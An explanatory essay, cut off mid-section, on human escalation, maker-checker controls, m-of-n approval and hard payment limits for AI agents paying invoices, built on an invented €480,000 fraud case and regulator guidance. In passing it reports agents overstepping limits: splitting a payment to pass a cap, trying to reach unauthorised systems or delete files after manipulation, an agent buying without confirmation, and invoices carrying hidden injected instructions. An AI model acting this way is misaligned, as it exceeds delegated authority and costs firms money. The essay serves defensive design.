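# Human escalation, thresholds and dual authorisation for automated payments

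## How an automated payment is released and where a person can stop it

An automated payment is a transfer of money that software prepares, and often sends, without a person handling it individually. Companies have paid wages and suppliers this way for decades. An AI agent, an AI system that plans and carries out steps towards a goal someone has set, can now read an invoice, work out that it is due, choose how to pay it and start the payment. The controls on the agent determine when it must stop and consult a person, whom it consults, and what that person can still prevent.

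The example throughout is an invented firm whose agent pays 10,000 supplier invoices a month, nearly all of them routine. One invoice, for €480,000, comes due at 17:40 on a Friday, and the supplier's bank details changed that Wednesday. The supplier may have switched banks, or a fraudster may have got into the supplier's email account and sent the firm a new account number in time for the next large bill. The two cases can look identical in the firm's records.

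### From instruction to recall

The payment begins as an instruction that records the payee, account, amount and date. The agent drafts this instruction after matching the invoice to an order and a delivery. At this point the firm can undo everything by deleting the draft, which nobody outside the firm has seen.

Next, someone with authority approves the instruction, or it is approved automatically under a rule that such a person wrote earlier. The firm can still withdraw the approval because it holds both the money and the instruction.

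Screening compares the payment with sanctions lists, looks for signs of fraud and checks whether the payee's name matches the holder of the account. The firm runs some of these checks and its bank runs others. A payment that fails may be rejected or put on hold. A hold stops the payment before release until a person or a further check decides what happens to it. At this point the money has not moved, and a hold is easy to undo.

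Release is the step at which the payment leaves the firm's control and goes to the payment system. After that, the firm can only ask for it to be cancelled. If the payment is waiting in a queue for the next batch, a quick call to the bank may get it cancelled. An instant payment spends almost no time in a queue, so there is little chance to stop it this way.

Settlement moves the money between the banks. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes settlement systems as deterministic, meaning that they execute whatever has passed the earlier controls without modifying or reinterpreting it. This makes payment systems dependable, but it also means that a €480,000 payment settles just as smoothly if it goes to a thief instead of the supplier. Once a transaction reaches legal finality, the point after which the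 law treats it as complete, an error may be difficult or impossible to reverse.

The remaining option is recall, in which the payer's bank asks the payee's bank to send the money back. Success depends on whether the money is still in the account and on whether the payee agrees or the law compels a return. A supplier who was paid twice will probably cooperate, but a thief will probably have emptied the account. Card schemes run a dispute process for card payments, but firms often pay invoices of this size by bank transfer.

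A person who wants to prevent a loss, rather than try to recover it afterwards, has to act before the payment is released. Davidovic and Tourpe build their proposal around that boundary. They divide payment technology into an intent layer, where an agent turns a goal into a structured instruction; a control and authorisation layer, where fixed rules test the instruction; and a settlement layer. They propose as a design principle that adaptive reasoning belongs in the intent layer, but do not claim that all existing systems work this way.

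Under the scheme, an instruction that fails the rules is either rejected or returned to the agent for revision. Suppose the firm's software refuses any single payment above €100,000. An agent whose €480,000 instruction is returned could split it into five payments of €96,000, each of which would pass. It could do this without intending to evade the limit, just by looking for a way to pay the bill that the software accepts. A limit on the running total per supplier would catch the split. So would escalation, which means passing the held payment, with the facts needed to judge it, to a person with authority to decide. Elsewhere in the note, Davidovic and Tourpe call for human approval of high-risk and high-value transactions, and this example shows why a rule check that reports only to the agent is a poor substitute.

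### What the software decides

In fixed-rule automation, people decide beforehand when a payment should be released by writing a rule such as "pay on the due date if the invoice, order and delivery note agree". The system then applies the rule without further judgement. In the 1980s, American Express used an early system of this kind, the Authorizer's Assistant, which encoded the reasoning of credit staff as "if–then" rules. According to Davidovic and Tourpe, such systems coped badly with criminals who changed their methods faster than anyone could update the rules. A fixed-rule system would pay the Friday invoice on time, to the new account, unless someone had written a rule about changed bank details.

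Statistical fraud scoring estimates how suspicious a payment is. It spread in the 1990s with products such as Falcon Fraud Manager, which used neural networks (models that learn patterns from large amounts of data) to score card transactions. Somebody has to set a threshold, the score above which a payment waits or fails. Visa now offers a tool that scores transfers between bank accounts in milliseconds and automatically approves, declines or flags them. The person who sets the threshold is therefore in effect deciding a very large number of payments at once, most of which no one will ever look at.

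An AI agent may decide which invoices to pay today, which payment route to use, and how to respond when a record does not match. Its language model produces text by sampling from a probability distribution, so identical inputs can lead to different actions. Operators can reduce this variation, but Davidovic and Tourpe point out that a more predictable model does not guarantee the reproducibility that authorisation and settlement require. They add that under most payment regimes each payment order should trace back to an instruction from the account holder, and an agent working under a general grant of authority may have no such instruction for a particular invoice.

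An agent also includes the software around its model. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) call this software a "harness" in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how developers build these systems. The harness holds the model's tools, constraints, logs and control points, and they argue that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changing it rather than the model. If a firm writes "never pay more than €100,000 without asking" into the agent's prompt, compliance depends on how the model interprets that sentence. The firm can instead put the limit into the software that holds the banking credentials, which then blocks any larger payment, whatever the model produces.

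The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, took a more cautious position on agents in its final guidance on AI, published in October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB dropped a line from its June draft about treating agents as "synthetic employees" and replaced it with a warning that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. If an agent's goal is to avoid late-payment charges, a literal reading of that goal favours paying the Friday invoice. A fixed rule changes only when someone edits it, but an agent's behaviour can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, according to the guidance as reported in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

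### Approval before, intervention during, review after

People can oversee a payment system at three points. They can approve a payment before the system releases it, watch the system as it runs by itself and interrupt it, or review completed payments for errors and correct the system. Only prior approval or timely intervention can keep the €480,000 in the account. Reviewers can still find that the firm accepted a change of bank details on the strength of one email, which lets the firm prevent the same mistake on the next invoice.

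The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), uses more fine-grained terms, which also appear in much of the later debate. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the example.

| Form of oversight | What people do | At the invoice-paying firm |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision the AI makes | A clerk approves all 10,000 invoices |
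| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically, or only where necessary | A treasury manager sees the invoices that the software flags |
| Human-in-command | Set the extent of autonomy and the guardrails | The finance director decides what the agent may pay alone |
| Kill switch | Halt or constrain the system | Staff suspend payments to every account changed in the past week |
| Contestability | Appeal against an output and seek redress | A supplier challenges a payment that the agent refused |

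The firm can combine these forms by running its agent with a human on the loop and requiring prior approval only for the few invoices that look risky. The number of invoices is a reason to do so. Approving all 10,000 at two minutes each would take about 333 hours a month, the full working time of roughly two people, and two minutes is not long enough to ring a supplier. If one invoice in a hundred needs approval, the firm has 100 decisions a month, or about five each working day.

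For agents that execute financial transactions, the FSB draft lists human approval or dual authorisation "above a certain value", limits on the agent's direct access to payment systems, and a record of everything the agent does. The draft doesn't specify the value, and its practices are not binding, so a bank or insurer can choose those that suit its size and risk. CNA reports that under the final version, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, which also leaves the choice of trigger to the firm. The draft is more specific about effective oversight, which requires an overseer with the ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

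Delaying or stopping payments also creates risks. Davidovic and Tourpe cite a Bank of England summary of discussions on AI, which raised the concern that waiting for human approval could increase liquidity risk (the risk of not having cash where it is needed) and make hedges less effective. They also warn that a badly designed kill switch can become a single point of failure, or a tool for an attacker who wants to shut payments down. They prefer graduated responses under distributed control. At the firm, for example, freezing only payments to recently changed accounts would stop the suspicious invoice while other suppliers still got paid. They also don't think human approval is enough by itself, especially when many failures happen at once and there is little time to respond.

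### The Friday invoice

At 17:40 the agent has the €480,000 payment ready. The payment meets two triggers, which are conditions that cause an escalation. The bank details changed recently, and the amount is above the firm's threshold, again assumed to be €100,000. The software therefore places a hold and escalates.

The firm has fixed the escalation target in advance so that the agent does not have to work out whom to ask. The target is a named person, here the treasury manager, with named deputies in case she has left for the weekend. She needs the invoice, the old and new account numbers, the name of whoever recorded the change, the evidence for it and the deadline for her decision. A message that reads only "€480,000 to a known supplier, approve?" omits the most important fact, which is that the supplier's account number has changed.

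She can confirm the change by calling the supplier on a number the firm held before Wednesday. The number in the email that announced the new account is useless, because if the email is fraudulent, the fraudster would answer the call. Even if she is satisfied, the firm's rules may require dual authorisation, which means two different people must approve a payment before it is released. This rule is also called dual control, maker-checker or the four-eyes principle.

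The bank details could instead change after both people have approved the invoice. They approve payment to the old account on Tuesday, for release on Friday. The details change on Wednesday, and on Friday the software attaches the new account number to a payment that already has two valid approvals. Re-screening is meant to catch such changes by repeating the firm's sanctions, fraud and payee checks just before release. For it to help here, the software must also treat a payment with a changed account as a new payment, so that the old approvals lapse.

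If no one answers, the system's default decides whether the payment is released. Holding a genuine payment until Monday may cost the firm interest and annoy a supplier, but releasing a fraudulent one may cost it €480,000, so on those figures a hold is the better default. The case for holding is weaker where a late payment would halt a delivery or breach a contract, and a firm that holds too many genuine payments will soon come under pressure to hold fewer.

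### Consulting more people and giving the agent more authority

Suppose the treasury manager is unsure and brings in the finance director. This is step-up, which means passing an escalation on to a more senior person or to more people. Step-up applies only to this one payment and leaves the agent's authority limit unchanged. That limit defines what the agent may pay without asking, by amount, payee, purpose and period.

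Widening the agent's authority limit means that people see fewer future payments. If the firm raises the threshold from €100,000 to €500,000, the amount of an invoice like this one no longer triggers an escalation, and only the changed bank details would stop its automatic release. Narrowing the authority lowers the limit again. A firm can record the limit in a mandate, a checkable grant of authority with an expiry date.

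Software can blur the difference between approving a payment and changing the authority limit. The FSB draft encourages firms to let AI systems learn from oversight decisions, for instance by tracking when humans override a recommendation. That is a sensible way to improve the agent's proposals. But if the finance director approves the Friday payment and the system then treats the new account as trusted, or large payments to this supplier as routine, approval of one invoice has become a standing permission that nobody chose to give. A change to the authority limit should be a separate decision by someone entitled to make it.

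Some people argue that two people should approve every large automated payment, because a single approver can make a mistake, be deceived or steal. Others argue that there are too many payments for people to judge each one usefully, so the firm should set fixed limits on what the agent can do and monitor it with software. A third view is that the agent should start with little authority and be given more as its record of correct payments grows.

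### How far agents make payments in late 2026

So far agents make few payments. In April 2026 Davidovic and Tourpe described adoption as "early and still limited", with most implementations helping people find and compare products while humans typically still reviewed and completed the purchase. The card networks' autumn results were similar. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, spoke of "early days" and said the numbers were rising week on week but were not yet significant overall, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported that agent payments between businesses showed promise at Visa, while AI-driven commerce as a whole remained low. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials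 Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026), but the number of partners reflects preparation and is little guide to how much money agents move.

The payment networks are now competing over business invoices. PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Earnings* found that their invoice-payment deployments range from pilots to generally available services. This puts the example firm fairly close to current practice, although a service can automate invoices without putting an agent in charge. According to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce*, the networks also want to set the rules for who may give an agent permission to pay, and it is still contested who bears the cost when an authorised agent makes the wrong payment.

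A Visa benchmark of 22 AI models, reported in The Paypers' *Visa launches benchmark for AI shopping agents*, gives some evidence on whether agents stop when they should. Each model tried 15 shopping tasks three times, and had to find out what the customer needed and decline to buy if nothing fitted. The models passed 57.2% of the tests overall, and the best passed 82.2%. They succeeded on all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time, an inconsistency one would expect from systems that sample their outputs. In 54% of the failed runs the model bought something anyway, which works out at about 23% of all runs ending in an unjustified purchase.

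Visa sells services meant to make such purchases trustworthy. The benchmark tests shopping, where the agent has to discover what someone wants. An invoice agent has a much narrower job, because it has an order to match and a known supplier. But the same failure, going ahead when it should have stopped, would hurt the example firm. The benchmark does not yet cover payment, though Visa plans to extend it to checkout, payment and order placement.

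## The case for two people on every large payment

The models in Visa's benchmark often went ahead when they should have stopped. An agent that makes this mistake can do little damage if it cannot release the money by itself. Banks reason the same way about their staff, and hold that no single error, fraud or compromised account should be enough to move a large sum. If one approval releases the Friday invoice, the firm loses €480,000 whether the clerk overlooked the new account number, was working with the fraudster, or had their password stolen. A second approver makes each of these losses less likely.

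How many errors a second approver prevents depends on how independently the two people work. Suppose a clerk and a manager each miss one wrong payment in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same wrong payment one time in a hundred. If the manager tends to trust the clerk and misses half of the wrong payments the clerk lets through, the pair will miss one in twenty, which is five times as many. How independently approvers work in practice is an empirical question, but even if they don't check independently, a dishonest clerk will need an accomplice and an intruder will need a second login.

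### Separation of duties

Dual authorisation is one application of separation of duties, the practice of dividing a task so that no one person can both commit a fraud and hide it. David Clark and David Wilson turned this practice into a model for computer systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military systems of the time mainly controlled who could read secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worried more about who could alter records, because fraud and error both produce false entries in the books.

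Their example, which resembles the invoice firm, is a company that authorises a purchase, records the delivery, records the invoice and authorises the payment. If a different person handles each step, the books will match what happened unless several of them conspire. An employee who handles every step can order goods from a company that does not exist, record a delivery that never came and pay the bill.

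The model protects important records, such as balances and supplier account numbers, by letting people change them only through approved programs. Each program must leave the books consistent, so a program that debits one account must credit another. Programs must also validate or reject any data from outside, and record every change in a log that nobody can edit. The system keeps a list of which users may run which programs on which records, and someone checks it for combinations that would let one user complete a fraud alone. Whoever certifies a program may not run it.

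The email announcing the supplier's new bank details is data from outside the firm. If the firm copied the number into its supplier records on Wednesday without calling the supplier, it broke the validation rule two days before the invoice was due. The agent can also read email, edit supplier records and start payments. Under the model, no single user could hold all three powers. The firm can fix this by giving the agent read-only access to supplier records and having a person make any changes.

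The engineer who writes the agent's instructions should not approve its payments either, because those instructions affect what the approver sees. The FSB draft applies similar reasoning to oversight in general, describing how firms assign monitoring after deployment to staff who took no part in design or development.

Two people can still conspire. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random for some operations, so that conspirators could not count on handling the same transaction. A firm with six eligible managers could have its software pick the approver at random after the clerk submits the payment. A dishonest clerk with one accomplice among the six would then get that accomplice about one time in six and risk exposure the rest of the time.

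### Maker-checker, step by step

Maker-checker builds separation of duties into a payment system. One person, the maker, prepares the instruction, and another, the checker, decides whether it goes ahead. With a clerk as maker, the Friday invoice would pass through these steps:

1. The clerk enters the payee, account number, amount, currency and date, and attaches the invoice, order and delivery note.
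2. The software locks these details and places a hold on the payment.
3. The software offers the payment to people entitled to check it. It excludes the clerk, anyone who edited the supplier's record, and anyone who may not approve as much as €480,000.
4. The treasury manager opens the documents herself, sees that the account has changed and calls the supplier on the old number.
5. She approves or rejects the payment under her own login. She cannot correct it. If the amount is wrong she sends it back, because a checker who edits a payment becomes its maker, and nobody has checked her version.
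6. The software re-screens the payment. It also confirms that the maker and checker are different people, that both were entitled to act, that the details are the ones they saw, and that nobody has used this approval before.
7. The software releases the payment once and logs who did what, and when.

A firm can have a second person check payments above a threshold, which depends on the cost of the extra delay and staff time.

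### What makes an approval real

Software can record two approvals when only one person has looked at the payment. A treasury manager may have one login for entering payments and another for checking them, or she may give a deputy her password before a holiday. The software should therefore use the staff register to check that the two logins belong to different people. Separate logins also need separate recovery procedures. If one administrator can reset both approvers' passwords, an intruder who takes over the administrator's account can supply both approvals.

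Such intrusions are a growing concern. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* says the FSB's June draft comes amid worries about what advanced AI means for financial firms' cyber security, which were prompted in part by Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos system.

The approvers also need separate sources of information. If the clerk and the manager both read only the fraudulent email, they will approve the fraud even if they are honest and careful. The manager's phone call helps because the fraudster does not control the supplier's old number. An agent can make the problem worse by writing a summary for the approvers, since any error in the summary reaches both of them. They should see the original invoice and the history of changes to the supplier's record.

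An approval must also apply to one exact payment. A system can ensure this with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the payment's details. Changing one digit of the account number produces a different code. Each approver signs the code with a private key. Just before release, the software recomputes the code from the instruction it is about to send. If the account changed on Wednesday, the new code does not match the one the approvers signed on Tuesday, and their approvals lapse.

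The hash has to cover the account number as well as the supplier's name, because in this fraud the name stays the same. It should also cover a unique payment number and an expiry date, so nobody can reuse the approvals to pay the invoice twice. The method still fails if malicious software shows an approver the old account number while she signs a hash of the new one. Showing the details on a separate device makes that attack harder.

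European law already contains a version of this rule. Since September 2019, European Union technical standards have required the code that authenticates an online payment to be specific to the amount and the payee, and a change to either invalidates the code. The standards allow an exemption for dedicated corporate payment systems with equivalent security, and they do not require a second person to approve a payment.

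### Two approvals out of several people

If a firm names exactly two approvers, its large payments stall whenever one of them is away. An m-of-n rule requires approvals from any m of n eligible people. For example, under a 2-of-3 rule, the treasury manager, her deputy and the finance director each hold a signing key, and any two of them can approve a payment. Some systems enforce the rule by counting valid signatures, while others split a single key into shares, any m of which can produce one signature.

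The table compares several rules using invented figures. Each person is reachable on a Friday evening 90% of the time, an attacker has a 1% chance of obtaining any one person's key, and what happens to one person is independent of what happens to the others.

| Approvals required | Chance that enough people are reachable | Chance that an attacker obtains enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 1% |
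| 2 of 2 | 81% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | about 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | about 0.001% |

On these figures, a 2-of-3 rule does better than a single approver on both measures. The advantage shrinks if the keys share a weakness, such as all three being stored on the same server.

The system counts keys but cannot check who holds them. If the firm gives its agent one of the three keys, the agent and one person can release a payment together, so the two-key rule no longer requires two people.

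### When an agent prepares the payment

In an ordinary maker-checker process, the maker is a person who has looked at the invoice and can answer for it. If an agent replaces that person, the checker is the only human left. The payment record still lists a maker and a checker, but one human mistake or one stolen login is now enough to release whatever the agent has drafted.

The agent may catch errors that a clerk would miss, such as a duplicate invoice from eight months ago. But anyone who can influence what the agent reads may be able to influence what it drafts. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the FSB's final report, in which a large life insurer tested its AI agents and found that manipulation could lead them to try to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. A fraudster could try something similar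 by hiding instructions in an invoice, and a checker who relied on the agent's description of that invoice could then be misled.

If dual authorisation means approval by two different people, the firm needs two human approvers in addition to the agent. The employee who requested the payment could be one of them if she specified the invoice and the account. A finance director who told the agent in January to "pay suppliers on time" has not approved Friday's payment, because she knew nothing about it. At the example firm, the obvious approvers are the treasury manager and a colleague who did not handle the change of bank details.

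### Whether software can be the second approver

A firm might save the second person's time by giving the job to other software. Financial firms and their supervisors are already exploring the use of AI to check AI. The FSB draft describes "AI-in-the-loop", in which AI tools monitor performance and raise alerts while people stay in control, and notes that firms may need it as they use AI more widely. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* cites a May 2026 toolkit from the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of securities regulators. According to the toolkit, some member authorities are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, which it calls "AI as a judge". The Asian Banker also observes that the FSB draft is stricter about agents that handle money.

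Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) make a more radical proposal in *Quantifying Trust*. They argue that technical safeguards can make an agent's failures less likely but cannot rule them out, so customers also need a guarantee of compensation. Their Agentic Risk Standard sets rules for holding and releasing money when a customer hires an agent. For work such as writing a report, the customer risks only the fee, which stays in escrow until someone has verified the result.

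For a currency trade, the agent needs the customer's money before anyone knows how the trade will turn out. So the standard adds an underwriter, which assesses the risk, charges a premium and promises to reimburse the customer for specified failures. The underwriter may also require the agent's provider to put up collateral, which the provider forfeits if a covered failure occurs. The software allows only certain actions at each stage of the job, and money moves only when the conditions for that stage hold. These controls resemble Clark and Wilson's approved programs.

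The standard, however, allows a software assistant to act as the customer's agent. Hua and colleagues reserve only one role for a human, the "override signer", who can authorise exceptions, and that role is optional. Under these definitions, an agent and an underwriter could release the customer's money without a person signing for it.

An underwriter has a strong incentive to assess the risk properly because it will pay for the loss, but it can still profit from insuring a payment that is quite likely to be wrong. Suppose one in a hundred payments like the Friday invoice is fraudulent, and the firm never recovers the money. The expected loss is 1% of €480,000, or €4,800 per payment. An underwriter that charges €6,000 per payment can expect to profit by letting all of them through, including the fraudulent one. The contract may compensate the firm, but the thief still has the money, and the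 firm has paid €6,000 to cover a risk that a phone call might have removed. The treasury manager should approve the payment only if the supplier really did change banks, but the underwriter can approve it whenever the premium covers the risk.

The evidence for the standard is also thin so far. Hua and colleagues tested it in a simulation, using risk and contract figures they supplied from outside the model. Two of the researchers work at t54.ai, which publishes the software.

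Software can still strengthen dual authorisation if the firm lets it block payments but not approve them. A fraud model could then stop a payment that both managers had approved, but it could not approve one in a manager's place. Replacing a manager with the model weakens the control, especially if it is a second copy of the model that prepared the payment and relies on the same forged email.

### What supervisors ask for

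The FSB draft of 10 June 2026 lists dual authorisation as an alternative to human approval for agents' larger transactions, so a firm could follow the draft with a single approver. The draft describes these controls as examples of what financial institutions do, and as especially relevant where agents handle customers' funds.

The draft is stricter about access to payment systems and would require a person to carry out the final step. At the example firm, the agent would prepare a payment file and an employee would submit it to the bank. An agent that forged both approvals would still have no connection for sending the money. The draft also suggests investigating people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, since they may be rubber-stamping them.

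The FSB published its final text on 15 October, with 12 voluntary practices, as in the draft. DIGIT reports that the revisions covered agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. According to CNA, the FSB strengthened its recommendations on AI agents partly because of financial institutions' growing interest in the technology, and now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses. PYMNTS reports that the final text also warns that highly autonomous agents may act outside their intended boundaries and take unauthorised or erroneous actions.

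The risk-based triggers that the final text calls for could send more payments to a person for review, such as a €40,000 payment to a recently changed account. But a firm could also argue that a very large payment to a long-standing supplier is low-risk and needs no approval. The final text also drops the phrase "synthetic employees", which might have encouraged firms to count an agent as one of the two people. Coverage by DIGIT, CNA and PYMNTS does not mention dual authorisation, so it does not show whether the FSB kept the June wording.

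Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) notes that firms can build the final practices into their existing frameworks. A bank that already requires two people to approve a large transfer could apply the same rule when an agent prepares one.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* that AI agents might act without human validation and approval, or exceed the authority their users intended. It suggested that firms consider where they need a human in the loop. The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA's existing supervision rule binds brokerage firms and covers transfers of customers' money to third parties.

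Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and applies across industries. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints and gives payments as an example of an irreversible action that may need such a checkpoint, but it does not call for two approvers.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) followed with guidance in November. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond providing information to initiate transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Firms must identify which of these activities require authorisation (here, the regulator's permission to offer the service).

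Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm remote biometric identifications, not payments. If a system matches a face in a crowd against a database, for example, nobody may act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. It also does not cover a fingerprint check that only confirms an approver's identity.

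| Text | Binding? | Does it reach payments? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB draft, June 2026 | No | Yes | Human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value |
| FSB final text, October 2026 | No | Yes, as part of its guidance on agents | Human approval at risk-based triggers |
| FINRA report | No, though FINRA's supervision rule is | Through the supervision rule | Firms to consider where a human should oversee agents |
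| Singapore framework | No | Yes, as an example | Human approval at significant checkpoints |
| FCA guidance | The permission requirements behind it are | Yes | Firms to identify activities that need permission |
| EU payment authentication standards | Yes | Yes | Authentication tied to the amount and payee |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, once the Act's high-risk duties apply | No | Two people to confirm a biometric match separately |

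None of these texts requires a firm to have two people approve a large payment. A firm that wants such a rule could borrow the wording of Article 14, which requires "natural persons" and so rules out software as an approver. Article 14 also requires those people to verify the match separately, so a second approver could not rely on the first one's decision.

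## The case for fixed limits and machine monitoring instead of case-by-case approval

Two people can independently check each large payment when such payments are rare. A processor that handles 100 payments a second would need 12,000 people working at any given moment to give each payment a single two-minute check. Advocates of fixed limits therefore argue that people should decide in advance what an agent may pay, and that software should apply their decision to every payment.

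*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this argument about computer security, where a defensive system may have only seconds to cut off a machine that is leaking data. It argues that case-by-case approval at that speed would be "theatre" and that organisations would eventually drop it. Instead, it proposes that an accountable person set an action envelope beforehand. The system acts immediately within the envelope, and people audit the results later. Actions outside the envelope need prior approval, and the system cannot take them if there is no time to wait for it.

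An action qualifies for the envelope if the organisation can undo it soon enough. Staff can reconnect a machine they cut off by mistake, but a firm often cannot recover a released payment. An envelope for payments therefore has to be based on how much money the firm can afford to lose before somebody notices.

### What a required approval can hide

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee software used in government decisions. Some barred decisions made solely by an algorithm, some told officials to keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded from the evidence he reviewed that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies legitimise flawed systems by assuming they can. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm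 and cite the human check as the safeguard. When the algorithm does harm, the blame tends to fall on the official who signed off.

The same thing could happen at the invoice firm. Its board reads that a person approves every payment, so nobody asks why the agent accepts new bank details from an email. After a fraud, investigators find that a clerk approved 300 invoices that day. Without the clerk, the firm would have had to fix how it changes bank details or stop the agent from paying.

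Green would require a government agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case. A private firm's invoices will not get a public review, but the demand for evidence applies equally to a firm that replaces its approvers with fixed limits, since limits can also give a board false comfort.

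Banks and brokers have reached part of the same conclusion for their own reasons. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents three large trade associations in Europe, Asia and the United States, responded to the FSB's June draft on 21 July. GFMA (2026) asked the FSB to avoid wording that seems to require human oversight of every use of AI. It wanted supervisors to judge oversight by whether it works rather than by whether a review step formally exists. It argued that for lower-risk uses, automated controls, alerts, comparison with other models and independent testing may be more sustainable than manual reviews that add nothing.

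GFMA also objected to prescriptive guidance in general. It asked the FSB to present its examples and lists of controls as optional, because rigid rules about particular technologies would soon be out of date. It argued that approving a system before deployment is not enough if its capabilities can change afterwards. Firms therefore need to monitor agents continuously and keep records that let an auditor follow an agent's work step by step.

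GFMA's members would bear the cost of extra approvals, and the letter contains no measurements of how well automated oversight performs. Its argument for automation also covers only lower-risk uses. The invoice firm could cite the letter to support leaving 9,900 routine invoices to software, but the letter hardly supports doing the same with the €480,000 invoice that has new bank details.

### Limits that the agent cannot change

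A limit does little if the agent can ignore it. Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, describes a Washington Post journalist whose shopping agent, OpenAI's Operator, spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him to confirm. The agent bypassed its safety guardrails. If the journalist's bank had required a code from his phone, the purchase would have failed regardless of what the agent did.

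The invoice firm can get the same protection by putting its limits in a payment gateway, the software that holds the firm's banking credentials. The agent cannot edit those limits, the gateway's clock or the record of its own spending.

| Control | What the gateway checks | Effect on the Friday invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | The amount, against €100,000 | Holds it |
| Cap per period | This payment plus everything paid in the past 24 hours | Holds it if the total exceeds the cap |
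| Permitted payees | The account number, against an approved list | Holds it, unless someone has already approved the new account |
| Expiry | The date on which the agent's mandate ends | Stops it if the mandate has run out |
| Revocation | A list of mandates that staff have cancelled | Stops it if the agent's mandate is on the list |
| Kill switch | Whether staff have suspended the agent | Stops it, along with the agent's other payments |

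If a cap applies per calendar month, an agent can spend all of it on the 31st and again on the 1st, whereas a rolling window counts both days together. If two payments arrive at the same instant, the gateway may check both against the same running total and pass both, so it has to check the total and add to it in one step. Revocation works only if the gateway checks the revocation list just before releasing a payment, and it should hold the payment if it cannot reach the list. Expiry needs no message, so it is a useful backstop when a revocation does not arrive.

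Some payments should be blocked even if someone approves them. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), which proposes controls for AI agents in regulated finance, uses two filters. The first removes decisions that nobody may authorise. The second removes those that this agent may not take alone, given its role and the risk. If C is the first filter, A is the second and D is the set of all possible decisions, the agent may carry out A(C(D)) by itself. At the firm, a €40,000 payment to a long-standing account passes both filters. The Friday invoice passes the first but not the second, so it goes to a person. A payment to a company under sanctions fails the first, so it stays blocked even if two managers sign it.

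*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that people must decide in advance which actions need review and which nobody may delegate, and record the decision as policy. It also argues that an agent's authority should narrow as the evidence behind its actions gets thinner. For example, if the bank's payee-name checking service goes down, the gateway could cut the cap from €100,000 to €10,000 until the service returns. The cap would then change during the day, but only according to a rule that people wrote beforehand.

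### The stock market's older version

US brokers have worked under compulsory software limits for more than a decade. Some used to let fast-trading customers send unchecked orders to an exchange under the broker's name. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which requires automated controls between the customer and the exchange.

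The controls must reject any order that would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates and orders whose price or size looks wrong, either individually or over a short period. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer cannot loosen them to get a trade through. The broker reviews the system regularly, and its chief executive certifies it every year.

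People set the thresholds, answer for them and change them when they prove wrong, but nobody approves individual orders. A payment gateway works the same way, with the agent in the customer's place. The rule also shows that regulators will accept, and even require, software limits where human approval would be too slow.

The comparison has limits. A trader who buys the wrong shares can usually resell them, perhaps at a loss, but a firm that pays a thief has no asset to resell. The rule caps a broker's exposure but does not cover whether a trade is sensible. Thresholds also have to be connected to the orders they are meant to stop, as Knight Capital discovered in 2012 when faulty software cost it more than $460 million in under an hour.

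### A purchase with nobody present

Rule 15c3-5 relies on one broker's private settings. When an agent shops on the open internet, the merchant and the card company also need to know what it may spend. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let them check. It has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login, so that no single platform controls it (Google, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Google announced the donation on 28 April 2026 (PYMNTS, *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*). A FIDO Alliance working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is now developing specifications for purchases by agents.

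AP2 expresses an agent's authority as signed mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the merchant's payment processor and to the credential provider, which supplies the shopper's card or other means of payment. Each mandate can be open, listing conditions for a purchase not yet found, or closed, authorising one exact purchase.

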